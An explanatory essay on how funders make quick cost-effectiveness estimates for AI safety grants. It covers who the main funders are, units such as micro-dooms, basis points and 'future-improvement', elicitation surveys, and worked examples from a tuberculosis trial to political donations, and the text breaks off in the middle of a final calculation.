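# Quick, published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety grants: how they are made and why few funders publish them

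## What a rough cost-effectiveness estimate is, and who funds AI safety

A back-of-the-envelope calculation, or BOTEC, is a rough numerical estimate of a grant's cost-effectiveness, the expected good it does per dollar. Global health donors have used such estimates for nearly two decades. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Philanthropists now spend around a billion dollars a year on it, but they seldom publish a cost-effectiveness estimate for any grant.

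### How the arithmetic goes

The most detailed examples from a large AI safety funder come from its work on other causes. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) gives simplified versions of the calculations behind four real grants, with the recipients' names changed. One grant went to a $320,000 trial of atorvastatin, a cheap generic statin, added to the standard treatment for tuberculosis. Staff expected about 5.5 million people to be on that treatment by the time the last confirmatory trial reported. If 60% of them took the drug, and it cut their risk of death by 0.6 percentage points, about 19,900 fewer people would die each year. The funder counts 27 lost years of healthy life for each of these deaths and values a year at $100,000, so one year of the improved treatment is worth about $54 billion, which is a measure of welfare rather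 than money anyone receives. Staff guessed that the grant would bring the treatment forward by one year.

The trials might of course fail. Expected value is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, and staff put the chance of success at 40%, which turns $54 billion into $21.6 billion. They then divided by $7 million, their guess at the cost of all the research and rollout still to come:

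($54 billion × 40%) ÷ $7 million ≈ 3,000

Each dollar should buy about $3,000 worth of benefit. If staff had divided by the $320,000 alone, the ratio would have been more than twenty times higher, and they would have credited the grant with the results of money that others had yet to spend.

More than a year later, the same staff reviewed their inputs, which they could correct one by one because they had written each of them down. They now thought 30% was a better guess than 40%, a speed-up of three years better than one, and 18 years to widespread use more realistic than eight. With tuberculosis cases falling by 2% a year, as in the original model, these changes together raise the estimate by a factor of about 1.8.

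Funders compare a ratio like the trial's 3,000 with a bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which they will make a grant. In 2025 Coefficient's bar for global health was slightly over 2,000, so the trial cleared it. How far a grant clears the bar matters more than whether it narrowly does so. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay addressed to a new grantmaker, gives an example in which moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one ten times as good creates $9 million of extra value, while moving it to one 1.5 times as good creates $500,000. A crude model can therefore still be useful, because the differences worth most are also the easiest to see.

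An estimate also depends on the counterfactual share, the part of a result that would not have happened without the grant. Another of Coefficient's examples is a small fundraising group that spent about $300,000 and raised about $800,000 for charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. A survey suggested that 15% of the money came from people who had already come across the idea of effective giving elsewhere, so staff counted only 85% of it, or $2.27 raised per dollar spent. A discount of more than 25% would have put the group below the bar for this kind of work, which is $2 per dollar, so the outcome depends quite heavily on donors' survey answers.

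This share is different from a share of credit. Coefficient gave an animal welfare group 80% of the credit for the group's national victories and another organisation 20%. Shares of credit add up to 100%, but counterfactual shares don't have to. If neither group could have won alone, the whole victory depended on each of them, so each group's counterfactual share would be 100%.

Average cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar over everything spent, while marginal cost-effectiveness is the good done by the next dollar. Suppose a training programme produces 100 researchers on $10 million, and another $1 million would add three. The average is ten researchers per million dollars, but a donor deciding whether to give the extra million should consider only the three it would add. In the fundraising example, Coefficient's $2.27 is an average over about two and a half years of past fundraising,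 which staff used as a forecast for the next two years. That is reasonable if the group can keep finding donors as easily as before.

### GiveWell's model

Most people who ask for published cost-effectiveness estimates in AI safety have GiveWell in mind. It recommends global health charities and publishes its cost-effectiveness models as spreadsheets. A reader who thinks GiveWell puts too high a value on averting a child's death, or overestimates how well a bed net works after two years' use, can copy the sheet, change the cell and see how the result changes. Many of the cells are based on randomised trials, in which researchers gave a treatment to some people or villages and not to others and measured the difference. Funders take the results seriously. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, calls the recommendations the "gold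 standard" of evidence-backed global health giving and announces commitments from Coefficient and its main donor that total $4.5 billion over three years.

AI safety has no such trials. A trial needs an outcome that happens often enough to count, and an AI catastrophe would happen once or not at all. Researchers can count papers, trained staff or laws passed, but no experiment measures how much a law lowers the risk. There is also little time for trials. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for public estimates of AI safety charities. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety at Coefficient, replied that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. In eight years, a line of technical research can gain and lose popularity, and an organisation that works with one political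 party can lose much of its value in a single election.

Michael Dickens, another respondent, thought it impossible to match GiveWell's rigour. But he thought very rough estimates were quite possible and underrated, even if estimators would have to make up some of the numbers and readers would dispute them. He seems right to distinguish the two. Even without trials, anyone can put a model in a public spreadsheet and let readers change the guesses.

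### Whose money it is, and who decides

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient's staff find and investigate the grants, and they also advise dozens of other donors. In May 2026 they expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants that year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a recruitment post by Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI teams.

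Longview Philanthropy advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It investigates the opportunities, and its clients provide the money and make the final decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations, many of them from individuals, and a small group of fund managers decides where they go.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Six to twelve temporary recommenders rate the applicants, and an algorithm converts their ratings into grant amounts. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the 2025 round totalled $34.33 million, 86% of it for AI safety. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has been a recommender, described the job in a reply to lukeprog as spending a month or two looking into organisations and then allocating millions of dollars.

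Manifund spreads the decision even more widely. It gives budgets of donors' money to "regrantors", most of whom have other jobs, and each uses their own judgement to choose which projects to fund. Thirteen of them gave away $2 million in 2025.

Several newcomers appeared in 2026, including grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects seeking money, with reviews of them. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a first round of $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, with every application, review and decision made public. The donor Anton Makiievskyi pays for the round. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the best commenters receive some of the budget to give away. Lightcone Commons, from the team that runs the discussion forum LessWrong, has completed its first round. It lets several funders read the same evaluations and split the cost of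 projects they all like. Each funder controls its own money, and the evaluators earn 2% of whatever funders choose to route through them. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million in the autumn for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.

Listing these sums side by side is a little misleading because they differ so much. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, was eighty times what Manifund's regrantors gave away in all of 2025.

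Funding for AI safety is rising quickly. In March 2026, Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year across the whole field and expected more than $1 billion soon. Two months later, Coefficient expected to spend $1 billion on AI in 2026 from a single donor, Good Ventures. Much of the future funding depends on the staff and early investors of AI companies, who can sell their shares once the companies go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. The projection covers all causes, and Coefficient hopes to advise some of these donors. If a twentieth of the money went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion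 a year, twice what Coefficient expected to spend on AI from Good Ventures in 2026.

Chen (2026) mentions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had gone public by late November. Chen, who founded Manifund, worries more about a crash in the value of AI companies. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would hit old and new donors together. He asked a handful of informed people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

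### The proposal

For each large grant, say of $1 million or more, the funder would publish a short calculation with its inputs. Trazzi had asked for something similar, such as a statement that $10 million to a given organisation would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by 2035 by 0.01% to 0.1%, and he was content with a tenfold range.

The threshold would not affect most of the smaller funders. No grant in grantmaking.ai's first round comes near $1 million, and Manifund planned to give its 2026 regrantors initial budgets of $50,000 to $200,000 each. Coefficient would bear most of the burden, followed by Longview's clients and SFF, for its larger awards.

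The inputs matter as much as the answer, because readers can't test an estimate from the headline number alone. In a third example from Coefficient Giving, staff estimated a ratio of roughly 6,500 for a project of about $350,000 to develop a handheld scanner's use in testing paint for lead. They gave a range for most of their guesses and reported that moving any one of them to its pessimistic end still left the grant above the bar of 2,000. Readers can use those ranges to change two guesses at once. If the method's share of the credit falls from 10% to 5%, and the share of the lead burden in countries that adopt it falls from 20% to 10%, both within the staff's ranges, the ratio drops to about 1,600. The grant may well have been a good one even so.

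People who argue about the proposal tend to treat it as a single question, but someone could sensibly accept one part and reject another. Even enthusiasts disagree about whether to calculate at all. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* comes from a team that puts numbers on nearly everything, but it advises most other people not to make back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) because theirs are often "much worse than mere intuition". Coefficient Giving says its own methods are most developed in global health, so it is unclear how far a similar estimate could be relied on in AI.

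Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates in advising its clients. A funder could likewise use them for every grant it makes without sharing them outside the organization. Objections to publication, such as the embarrassment of a grantee with a low score, are therefore not reasons to skip the estimates.

Either a funder's own staff or an outsider could do this work. The staff know most about the grant, including what grantees tell them in confidence, but Hazell estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking. An outsider would know less but might cost the funder nothing. In his answer to Trazzi, Dickens offered to take commissions.

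## Choosing a unit in which different grants can be compared

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two applicants who each want all of it. One would research ways to stop advanced AI systems from taking control away from people, an outcome usually called AI takeover. The other would lobby for laws to stop a small group from using such systems to seize power. The funder can't compare the two by their output, because nobody knows how many research papers are worth one meeting with a legislator. A funder comparing only videos can count viewer-minutes, and one comparing only training programmes can count research-years. But to compare research with lobbying, a funder has to convert both into something it wants for its own sake.

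Global health funders compare grants by the years of healthy life they add. Lives work less well as a unit for AI safety, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations, and nobody knows how many people those generations would include. *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism* gives six estimates of what extinction this century would destroy, and they cover a "truly incredible range". If one donor expects 10²⁰ future people and another expects 10⁴⁰, they will disagree by a factor of 10²⁰ about how many lives a grant saves, even if they agree on how much it lowers the risk. It is easier to leave population out and measure the change in the probability of a catastrophe, or the percentage change in the value of the future.

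### Micro-dooms and basis points

A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an AI catastrophe. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 micro-dooms. A drop in the probability from 40% to 39% is 100 basis points, or 10,000 micro-dooms.

The smaller unit is useful for estimating the effect of a single career. In one simple model, 350 people work on AI safety, a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and each new person adds a little less than the one before. One more career then averts 49 micro-dooms. If each person instead adds the same amount, and 10,000 people would lower the risk by 10 points, one more career averts about 10. These inputs are all guesses. But if a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, averting even one micro-doom saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

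Basis points also clear up an ambiguity in percentages, such as the reduction of 0.01% to 0.1% in Trazzi's example. If the risk is 40%, a 0.01% reduction could mean subtracting one basis point, which leaves 39.99%, or subtracting 0.01% of the risk itself, which leaves 39.996%.

Estimators still have to say which catastrophe they mean. Trazzi asked only about extinction. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%…* (2021), the researcher Linch Zhang asked other forum members how much they would pay to reduce the risk by one basis point. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Zhang used a broader definition that included any catastrophe that would permanently leave the future with less than half the value it could have had, so a lasting worldwide dictatorship could qualify even if nobody died.

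The value of removing a basis point of risk also depends on timing. One of Zhang's respondents noted that cutting a yearly risk from 0.02% to 0.01% is worth much more than cutting one from 50.1% to 50%. Halving the small risk doubles the time civilisation can expect to last, from 5,000 years to 10,000. The cut from 50.1% to 50% removes ten times as many basis points but barely changes how long civilisation can expect to last.

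These units can also miss the value of work like that of the lobbyists in the opening example. Their laws might make the future much better if AI doesn't take over, without making takeover less likely. If "catastrophe" means takeover, their work would be valued at zero.

### Future-improvement

A donation adviser writing on LessWrong proposed a unit that covers both applicants. On the adviser's scale, 100 is the present expected value of the future and 0 is its value if the Sun explodes now. Raising the value from 100 to 101 is a 1% future-improvement. A grant is 1x if it buys future-improvement at a rate of 1% per $5 billion, so a 50x grant buys it at 1% per $100 million. The $5 billion figure is arbitrary, and the adviser chose it because it puts many decent opportunities between 1x and 20x.

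Converting basis points into this unit takes a little algebra. Let P be the probability of AI takeover and V the value of a future without it, and suppose that a future with takeover is worth nothing. The expected value of the future is then (1 − P) × V. Lowering P by one percentage point adds 1% of V, and as a proportion of the present expected value that is

1% × V ÷ ((1 − P) × V) = 1% ÷ (1 − P)

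If P is 40%, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a 1.67% future-improvement (1% ÷ 60%), so a 1% future-improvement requires a reduction of 0.6 points, or 60 basis points. At 1x, that reduction costs $5 billion, or about $83 million per basis point and $830,000 per micro-doom. On this scale, Trazzi's example of $10 million for one to ten basis points would be an excellent grant, at roughly 8x to 80x.

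A price per basis point is easy to understand but awkward to average. If a funder spends $100 million at $50 million per basis point and another $100 million at $200 million per basis point, the average of the two prices is $125 million. But the funder has bought 2.5 basis points for $200 million, or $80 million each. An ordinary average gives the right answer when the unit is good done per dollar, as in the 1x scale.

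The same algebra shows that reducing one risk by a basis point can be worth more than reducing another by the same amount. Preventing a civilisation-ending pandemic saves a future that AI may still take over. If the risk of such a pandemic is 2%, lowering it by one percentage point is worth 1% ÷ 98%, or 1.02%, compared with 1.67% for lowering takeover risk by one percentage point.

### How the probability of takeover changes the ranking

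Suppose the researchers' $10 million would lower the probability of takeover by 0.6 basis points, and the lobbyists' $10 million would make futures without takeover 0.01% better. The table compares the two grants for three values of P.

| Probability of takeover | Value of one point less risk | Price of a basis point at 1x | Research grant | Lobbying grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11% | $56 million | 3.3x | 5x |
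| 40% | 1.67% | $83 million | 5x | 5x |
| 80% | 5% | $250 million | 15x | 5x |

The lobbying grant stays at 5x because making every future without takeover 0.01% better raises the expected value by 0.01% whatever P is. The research grant becomes more valuable as P rises, because the expected value is lower and each point of risk removed is a larger share of it. Two funders who agree about these applicants could still choose differently if one is more pessimistic about AI. They probably wouldn't agree on everything, though, because someone who puts takeover at 80% may also think the problem is harder and expect the same research to reduce the risk by less than 0.6 basis points.

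The adviser's own guesses imply that both kinds of work could add a lot of value. At P = 40%, removing all risk of takeover would improve the future by about 67%. The adviser thinks the future would be about ten times as good if everyone were wise, careful and well coordinated, but calls that figure unstable. Even a small step towards that could be worth as much as a fair-sized cut in the risk of takeover.

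The assumption that takeover is worth exactly zero is also open to dispute. An AI that took over might still strike bargains with other agents whose values are good, which would make the result better than an empty universe. It might also occupy parts of space that aliens would otherwise have used better, which would make it worse. One reader wondered why anybody should expect better of the aliens, who could lose control of their own AI. If a future with takeover is worth a fraction v of one without, the value of one point less risk becomes

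1% × (1 − v) ÷ (1 − P + P × v)

With P at 40% and v at 20%, a point is worth 1.18% instead of 1.67%, and the price of a basis point at 1x falls to $59 million. With v at minus 20%, a point is worth 2.3% and the price rises to $115 million. The price nearly doubles across this range of v, but the guess about P matters more if people's guesses run from 10% to 80%.

None of this algebra measures how much a law or a paper improves the future, and the adviser finds estimating that the most confusing step. The adviser keeps standing estimates of what various intermediate goals are worth, and so only has to work out how far a grant advances each goal. But the adviser says these estimates can't be published, so readers know the unit but can't use it as its inventor does.

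### Two older bars on the same scale

In November 2021 Zhang gave three prices for reducing existential risk, which he called "very fragile". He was comfortable funding projects at about $100 million per basis point, provided the estimate was likely to hold up under further study. He leaned towards paying $300 million per basis point for urgent projects. He leaned weakly against paying $1 billion, but would still fund research and early work at that price. If P is 40% and a basis point of existential risk is worth as much as a basis point of the narrower takeover risk, these prices convert to about 0.8x, 0.3x and 0.08x.

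Zhang got the $100 million by working backwards from a project, which he wouldn't name, that people had once declined to fund and later thought worth funding. A friend divided all the movement's money by the risk that remained, applied a discount because the next dollar does less than the average one, and got a slightly lower figure. Another respondent's "very rough gut estimate" was $1 billion. A third assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities and arrived at $34 million to $340 million, but warned that this was the wrong way to do it. Most of the answers are within about a factor of ten of $100 million, which is somewhat reassuring, but nearly all of them are based on what people were already willing to pay.

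The $100 million was a proposed price for a basis point, and nobody had shown that any project could deliver one for that amount. In September 2022 Zhang added that the figures were off the cuff and that he worried about others building on them. He also thought there were more reasons to raise the price than to lower it. The adviser on LessWrong suggests that a dollar in late 2021 may have been worth four at the start of 2026, which would put Zhang's main bar at about 0.2x in 2026 money.

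The other old bar is much lower. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave a figure from around 2020 of $200 trillion per world saved. A whole world is 10,000 basis points, so this is $20 billion per basis point, which is 200 times Zhang's price and 0.0025x on the newer scale.

Another forum member explained the gap that had confused Zhang. Cotra's figure was for research into faster responses to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy staff had studied this research because its benefits seemed robust and it could absorb a great deal of money. Open Philanthropy regarded the figure as a lower bound on what its last dollar could do, and thought work on AI was more cost-effective.

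It is informative even as a lower bound. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, $20 billion per basis point comes to $25,000 per life saved, several times the roughly $5,000 it costs GiveWell's top charities to save one. A donor who cared only about people alive today would do better to fund bed nets. At 1x, under the same assumption, the cost per life is about $100. That looks much cheaper than bed nets, but it depends on a guess about takeover, which is much weaker evidence than a trial of bed nets.

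A funder's bar also shows little about what safety is worth to the people it protects. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, an economics paper, starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, and avoiding one basis point of risk would be worth $1,000. For the United States alone, that comes to about $340 billion, some 4,000 times the price at 1x. Philanthropists pay far less because their budgets are limited, so they set the bar by what else the money could buy.

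### Asking people for exchange rates

A funder who finds the conversions hard to derive might instead ask experienced people what they think one good is worth in terms of another. Scott Alexander tried this with readers of his blog who had experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking. He kept 50 of the 61 responses and discarded the rest, mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension question. His base unit was one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. He specified a typical graduate, not the last one admitted.

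The median respondent valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker as much as eight such researchers, or $125,000 each, which Alexander rounded to $100,000. At the rounded rate, respondents valued a five-point improvement in American AI policy at $8.1 million, about as much as 13 technical AI academics or 32.5 good video explainers. Separating policy people from technical people or giving more weight to experienced respondents made little difference. Alexander recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

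One reader found the estimates "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy", given that the United States can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another replied that the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million and seemed quite influential, so perhaps $8 million could buy that much improvement. Some readers couldn't tell how large the improvement was, even though Alexander had defined it as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th percentile to the 55th, by the respondent's own standard of a good outcome.

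Converting the answer into basis points suggests that the first reader was right. If grantmakers spend money at 1x, $8.1 million lowers the risk by about a tenth of a basis point, or ten micro-dooms. At 20x, it lowers the risk by only two basis points. That seems implausibly small for noticeably better AI policy in the country with most of the leading companies. Either the respondents undervalued policy, or they thought good grantmakers could do far better than 20x.

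The price of a researcher is also unsettled. Someone familiar with MATS's costs said that $100,000 was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort, which would make the programme a bargain. Another reader objected that the next person admitted is usually worse than the typical graduate, and that most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field. Stein-Perlman, who does prioritization research for donors concerned with the long-term future, has since suggested a much higher price for established researchers. He values a year of all AI safety nonprofits at about 50 billion marginal dollars, so a researcher who accounts for a five-thousandth of that is worth $10 million a year. This is 80 times the survey's figure for a whole new researcher. The two figures do not quite conflict, because Stein-Perlman thinks newcomers tend to add much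 less than average.

Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute described an app that collects many comparisons from each person instead of one (*Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*, 2021). The user sees two items at a time and enters how many times as valuable one is as the other. The app then converts the answers to a single scale on which a chosen reference item has a value of 1.

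Six researchers each spent an hour or two using it to value 15 pieces of research, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Sempere (2022) reported the results in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. The researchers ranked the pieces in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he rated the best piece about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about four trillion. The average was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

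Some of them also contradicted themselves. A chain of Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another (2 × 100 × 2), but when he compared the two directly he said 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent, yet one of his ratios was 10 through one chain of comparisons and 50,000 through another.

Leech defended wide ranges by multiplying three differences between a wiki stub and the book *Superintelligence*. The stub has perhaps 100,000 times fewer readers, deals with a question 1,000 times less important and contains 1,000 times fewer new ideas, which together make a difference in value of 11 orders of magnitude. Zhang, another participant, thought he had very little intuition about the effects of research he hadn't studied deeply, because most of the value depends on whether a few specific things happen. Some participants were also unsure what Sempere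 meant by "value", so part of the spread may come from how the question was worded.

Six months later, six researchers, four of them from the first group, valued nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 (Sempere 2022, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*). Most of them used both the app, which now accepted ranges, and a tree. In the tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant guessed that such a year lowers existential risk by 0.03%, or three basis points. At 1x, that is worth $250 million, 25 times Stein-Perlman's figure for a year of one researcher's work.

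The same person's two ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap. For a $429,770 grant to GovAI, an Oxford group that studies AI governance, two of the five people who used both methods gave ranges that didn't overlap.

After an hour's discussion, the researchers gave new estimates, which mostly agreed. All six ranges for GovAI overlapped, but one ran from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where the nine grants together were worth about 100, so it would have overlapped with almost any estimate. Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy, since people may have learned from one another or may just have deferred. He had also given everyone a briefing that included some of his own opinions. The exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant.

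Sempere ended up preferring to estimate risk reduction directly when a decision is important, and he tried this on GovAI. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2030 at 12%, the chance that it would then come from Britain at 30%, and the chance that the British developer would be DeepMind at 90%. He guessed that GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. He estimated a total risk reduction of 8.1 basis points, which even at Zhang's lowest price would be worth $810 million, far more than GovAI's budget.

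Those inputs actually multiply to 16.2 basis points. Sempere seems to have also multiplied by the 50%, although the rise of five points already accounts for it. The guess of five points matters more than this error, and Sempere thought a better estimate could be below half a point. One reader trusted the calculation even less than most such calculations because it left out what he considered GovAI's main contribution, bringing new people into the field.

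## Building an estimate for one large grant, step by step

Slips like Sempere's in the GovAI estimate are easy to make when a calculation grows one factor at a time. An estimator can guard against it by starting from a formula and filling in each factor once:

cost-effectiveness = (benefit if the project works × probability that it works × counterfactual share × years of speed-up) ÷ full cost

*Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) gives the shorter version that Coefficient Giving's staff use, which multiplies benefits per year by years of benefits and the chance of success, then divides by cost. The two versions agree if "years of benefits" counts only the years in which the benefits wouldn't have happened without the grant.

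The counterfactual share and the speed-up both describe what would have happened without the grant, so most estimates need only one of them. If a vaccine would have arrived five years later without the grant, the grant's benefit is five years of vaccination. The estimator shouldn't also discount for the chance that somebody else would have paid, because the five years already account for that. Both factors belong in one calculation only if they represent different possibilities, such as a 50% chance that another funder would have paid straight away and a five-year delay if nobody did. The estimator should use the benefit per year if the formula includes a speed-up, and the total benefit if it doesn't.

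### Where the inputs come from

For the size of a health problem, Coefficient's staff usually turn to the Global Burden of Disease study, an international compilation of figures on death and illness. They then convert years of healthy life into dollars. Hickman defines one of these dollars as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and values a rise in income at

$50,000 × ln(new income ÷ old income)

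where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling anybody's income for a year is therefore worth about $35,000, whether they started rich or poor. The funder values a year of healthy life as highly as three years of doubled income, or roughly $100,000, which is where the figure in the statin estimate comes from. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra year of life, so another funder could defend a very different number.

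AI safety has no mortality data to start from, so the estimator has to guess how much an intermediate result, such as a law or a new research group, would lower the risk or improve the future. This guess is usually the weakest number in the calculation.

The probability of success is easier to estimate when similar projects have a track record. For example, about half of drugs in a first-phase trial go on to the second phase, and staff adjust that base rate up or down for the drug in question. Coefficient also records its staff's predictions about grants. In a review of about 1,000 predictions, events that staff had thought about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time, so the predictions were slightly optimistic but accurate enough to be useful. An AI safety funder could get a base rate by counting how many of the groups it helped to start were still doing useful work three years later.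 That might be slow, since Stein-Perlman says a past grant is often no easier to evaluate than a new application.

By default, Coefficient guesses that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years. Staff assume a shorter speed-up when many others are working on the problem and a longer one when few are. For benefits that fade, they estimate how long each will last. A new policy, for example, might last only until the next election or budget.

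The application normally states how much money the grantee wants. If several funders share a project, Hickman credits each in proportion to its share of the cost, so a funder that pays half the cost of a project worth $10 million claims $5 million of that value. When nobody knows what the others spent, as with several charities lobbying for the same policy, staff make a subjective estimate.

How long this takes depends mostly on what the estimator already knows. Reading the budget takes minutes, and an hour or two may be enough to find a base rate or decide that there isn't one. Learning whether another funder would have paid requires calling other funders and waiting for replies. Estimating the size of the benefit could take days the first time, but almost no time the second if the estimator has kept a value for the goal to reuse. These times are guesses, though they fit with the three to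 five hours per grant that Sempere's group spent on Open Philanthropy's 2018 grants.

### The statin trial, factor by factor

The ratio of about 3,000 that Coefficient Giving estimated for the tuberculosis trial includes no separate counterfactual share, because the one-year speed-up already accounts for what would have happened without the grant. To estimate the benefit of $54 billion a year, staff started from the current number of new cases, assumed a fall of 2% a year for the eight years until the last trial finished, and kept the share of cases that get treatment constant. They counted only the 96% of cases that standard drugs can treat. In observed data, about 6% of these patients die despite treatment. Staff guessed that the statin would prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is the effect the trial was meant to measure. They assumed 60% uptake, which is higher than they assume for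 most new treatments, because the statin is cheap and already widely available.

The staff's later revisions raised the ratio to about 5,700, mostly because they lengthened the speed-up from one year to three. They chose three years because few other funders were interested and because they had backed the lead researcher before his most promising results came out. If they had used the funder's default of five years at the start, the original estimate would have been about 15,000. Nobody can observe the speed-up, but changing it affected the estimate much more than correcting the probability did.

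The $7 million cost could be too high or too low. If the first trial fails, nobody will run the later ones and much of the money will never be spent, so the estimate understates the grant's cost-effectiveness. But even if none of the $7 million went to research, it would come to only about $2 for each of the 3.3 million patients who would take the statin in a year, so it probably leaves out the tablets. Suppose tablets and delivery cost $5 a patient. At a 40% chance of success, that adds $6.6 million to the expected cost and lowers the original ratio to about 1,600, which is below the bar. Health ministries would pay most of that, and a funder may reasonably decide to give their spending less weight than its own. It should say so, however, because the decision changes the result.

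Other omissions could make the estimate too low or too high. The model ignores the sweat test for tuberculosis that the grant also supported, and any improvement in patients' health short of saving their lives. It also ignores newer treatments, which could leave fewer deaths for the statin to prevent.

### Three estimates from AI safety

The adviser who proposed the future-improvement unit illustrated it with three calculations for AI safety. Some of the inputs are the adviser's real beliefs and others are arbitrary placeholders, but they aren't marked as such. The calculations are therefore more useful for learning the method than for judging the recipients.

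One concerned Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had written legislation to regulate AI and was running for the US House of Representatives. The adviser supposed that a Bores victory would be worth a 0.25% future-improvement and that another $1 million would raise his chance of winning by six percentage points:

(0.25% × 6% ÷ $1 million) ÷ (1% ÷ $5 billion) = 75x

Each million dollars buys 0.015% of future improvement, so 1% would cost about $67 million, and $5 billion is 75 times that.

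Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). The loss is weak evidence against the estimate. If $1 million adds six percentage points to a candidate's chance of winning, it changes the winner in only about one race in 17.

The 6% can be checked against the campaign's finances. Six days before the vote, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that a group backed by investors in OpenAI had spent $7.6 million against Bores. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him, and an Anthropic investor, Chris Larsen, had pledged another $3.5 million. At a constant six points per million, the $10 million alone would have raised Bores's chances by 60 points, and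 Larsen's pledge would have added 21 more. That isn't believable in a crowded race with heavy spending on the other side, so the effect of another million must have fallen far by June. If it had fallen to one point, the same calculation would give 12.5x. An estimate for a campaign can go out of date within weeks, so a published one needs a date and the amount the campaign had already raised.

The adviser also says donors should use different bars for different kinds of money. Political money from small donors is scarcer than nonprofit money from large ones, so an estimate of 75x for a campaign contribution doesn't mean a foundation has missed a 75x grant.

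A second calculation was for a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The adviser imagined going from no AI safety super PAC to one with $50 million. Suppose this made it 0.1% more likely that the US government would be "great on AI safety forever", and that such a government would cut the risk of takeover by 30 points. With the probability of takeover at 40%, each point is worth a 1.67% future-improvement:

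(0.1% × 30 × 1.67% ÷ $50 million) ÷ (1% ÷ $5 billion) ≈ 5x

This is an average over the whole $50 million. The adviser thinks average cost-effectiveness is generally 1.5 to 50 times as high as marginal cost-effectiveness, so the next dollar to a super PAC that already had $50 million would be worth between 0.1x and 3.3x. After the Bores race, a donor could no longer create the first political group of this kind, because several were already spending.

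The two political examples are hard to reconcile. The super PAC's $50 million is estimated to improve the future by 0.05%, while Bores's victory alone was valued at 0.25%. A super PAC could match that entire 0.05% by raising one such candidate's chances of winning by 20 percentage points, which would take less than $4 million on the Bores figures. Bores may have been an exceptional candidate, or one of the placeholders may be far off. Estimators can catch this kind of conflict only when the estimates share a unit. The adviser considers finding and resolving such conflicts one of the skills that make the estimates worth having.

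The remaining calculation covers all AI safety nonprofits. The adviser supposed that a year of their work lowers the probability of takeover by 0.8 points and improves futures without takeover by 0.6%:

0.8 × 1.67% + 0.6% ≈ 2% future-improvement

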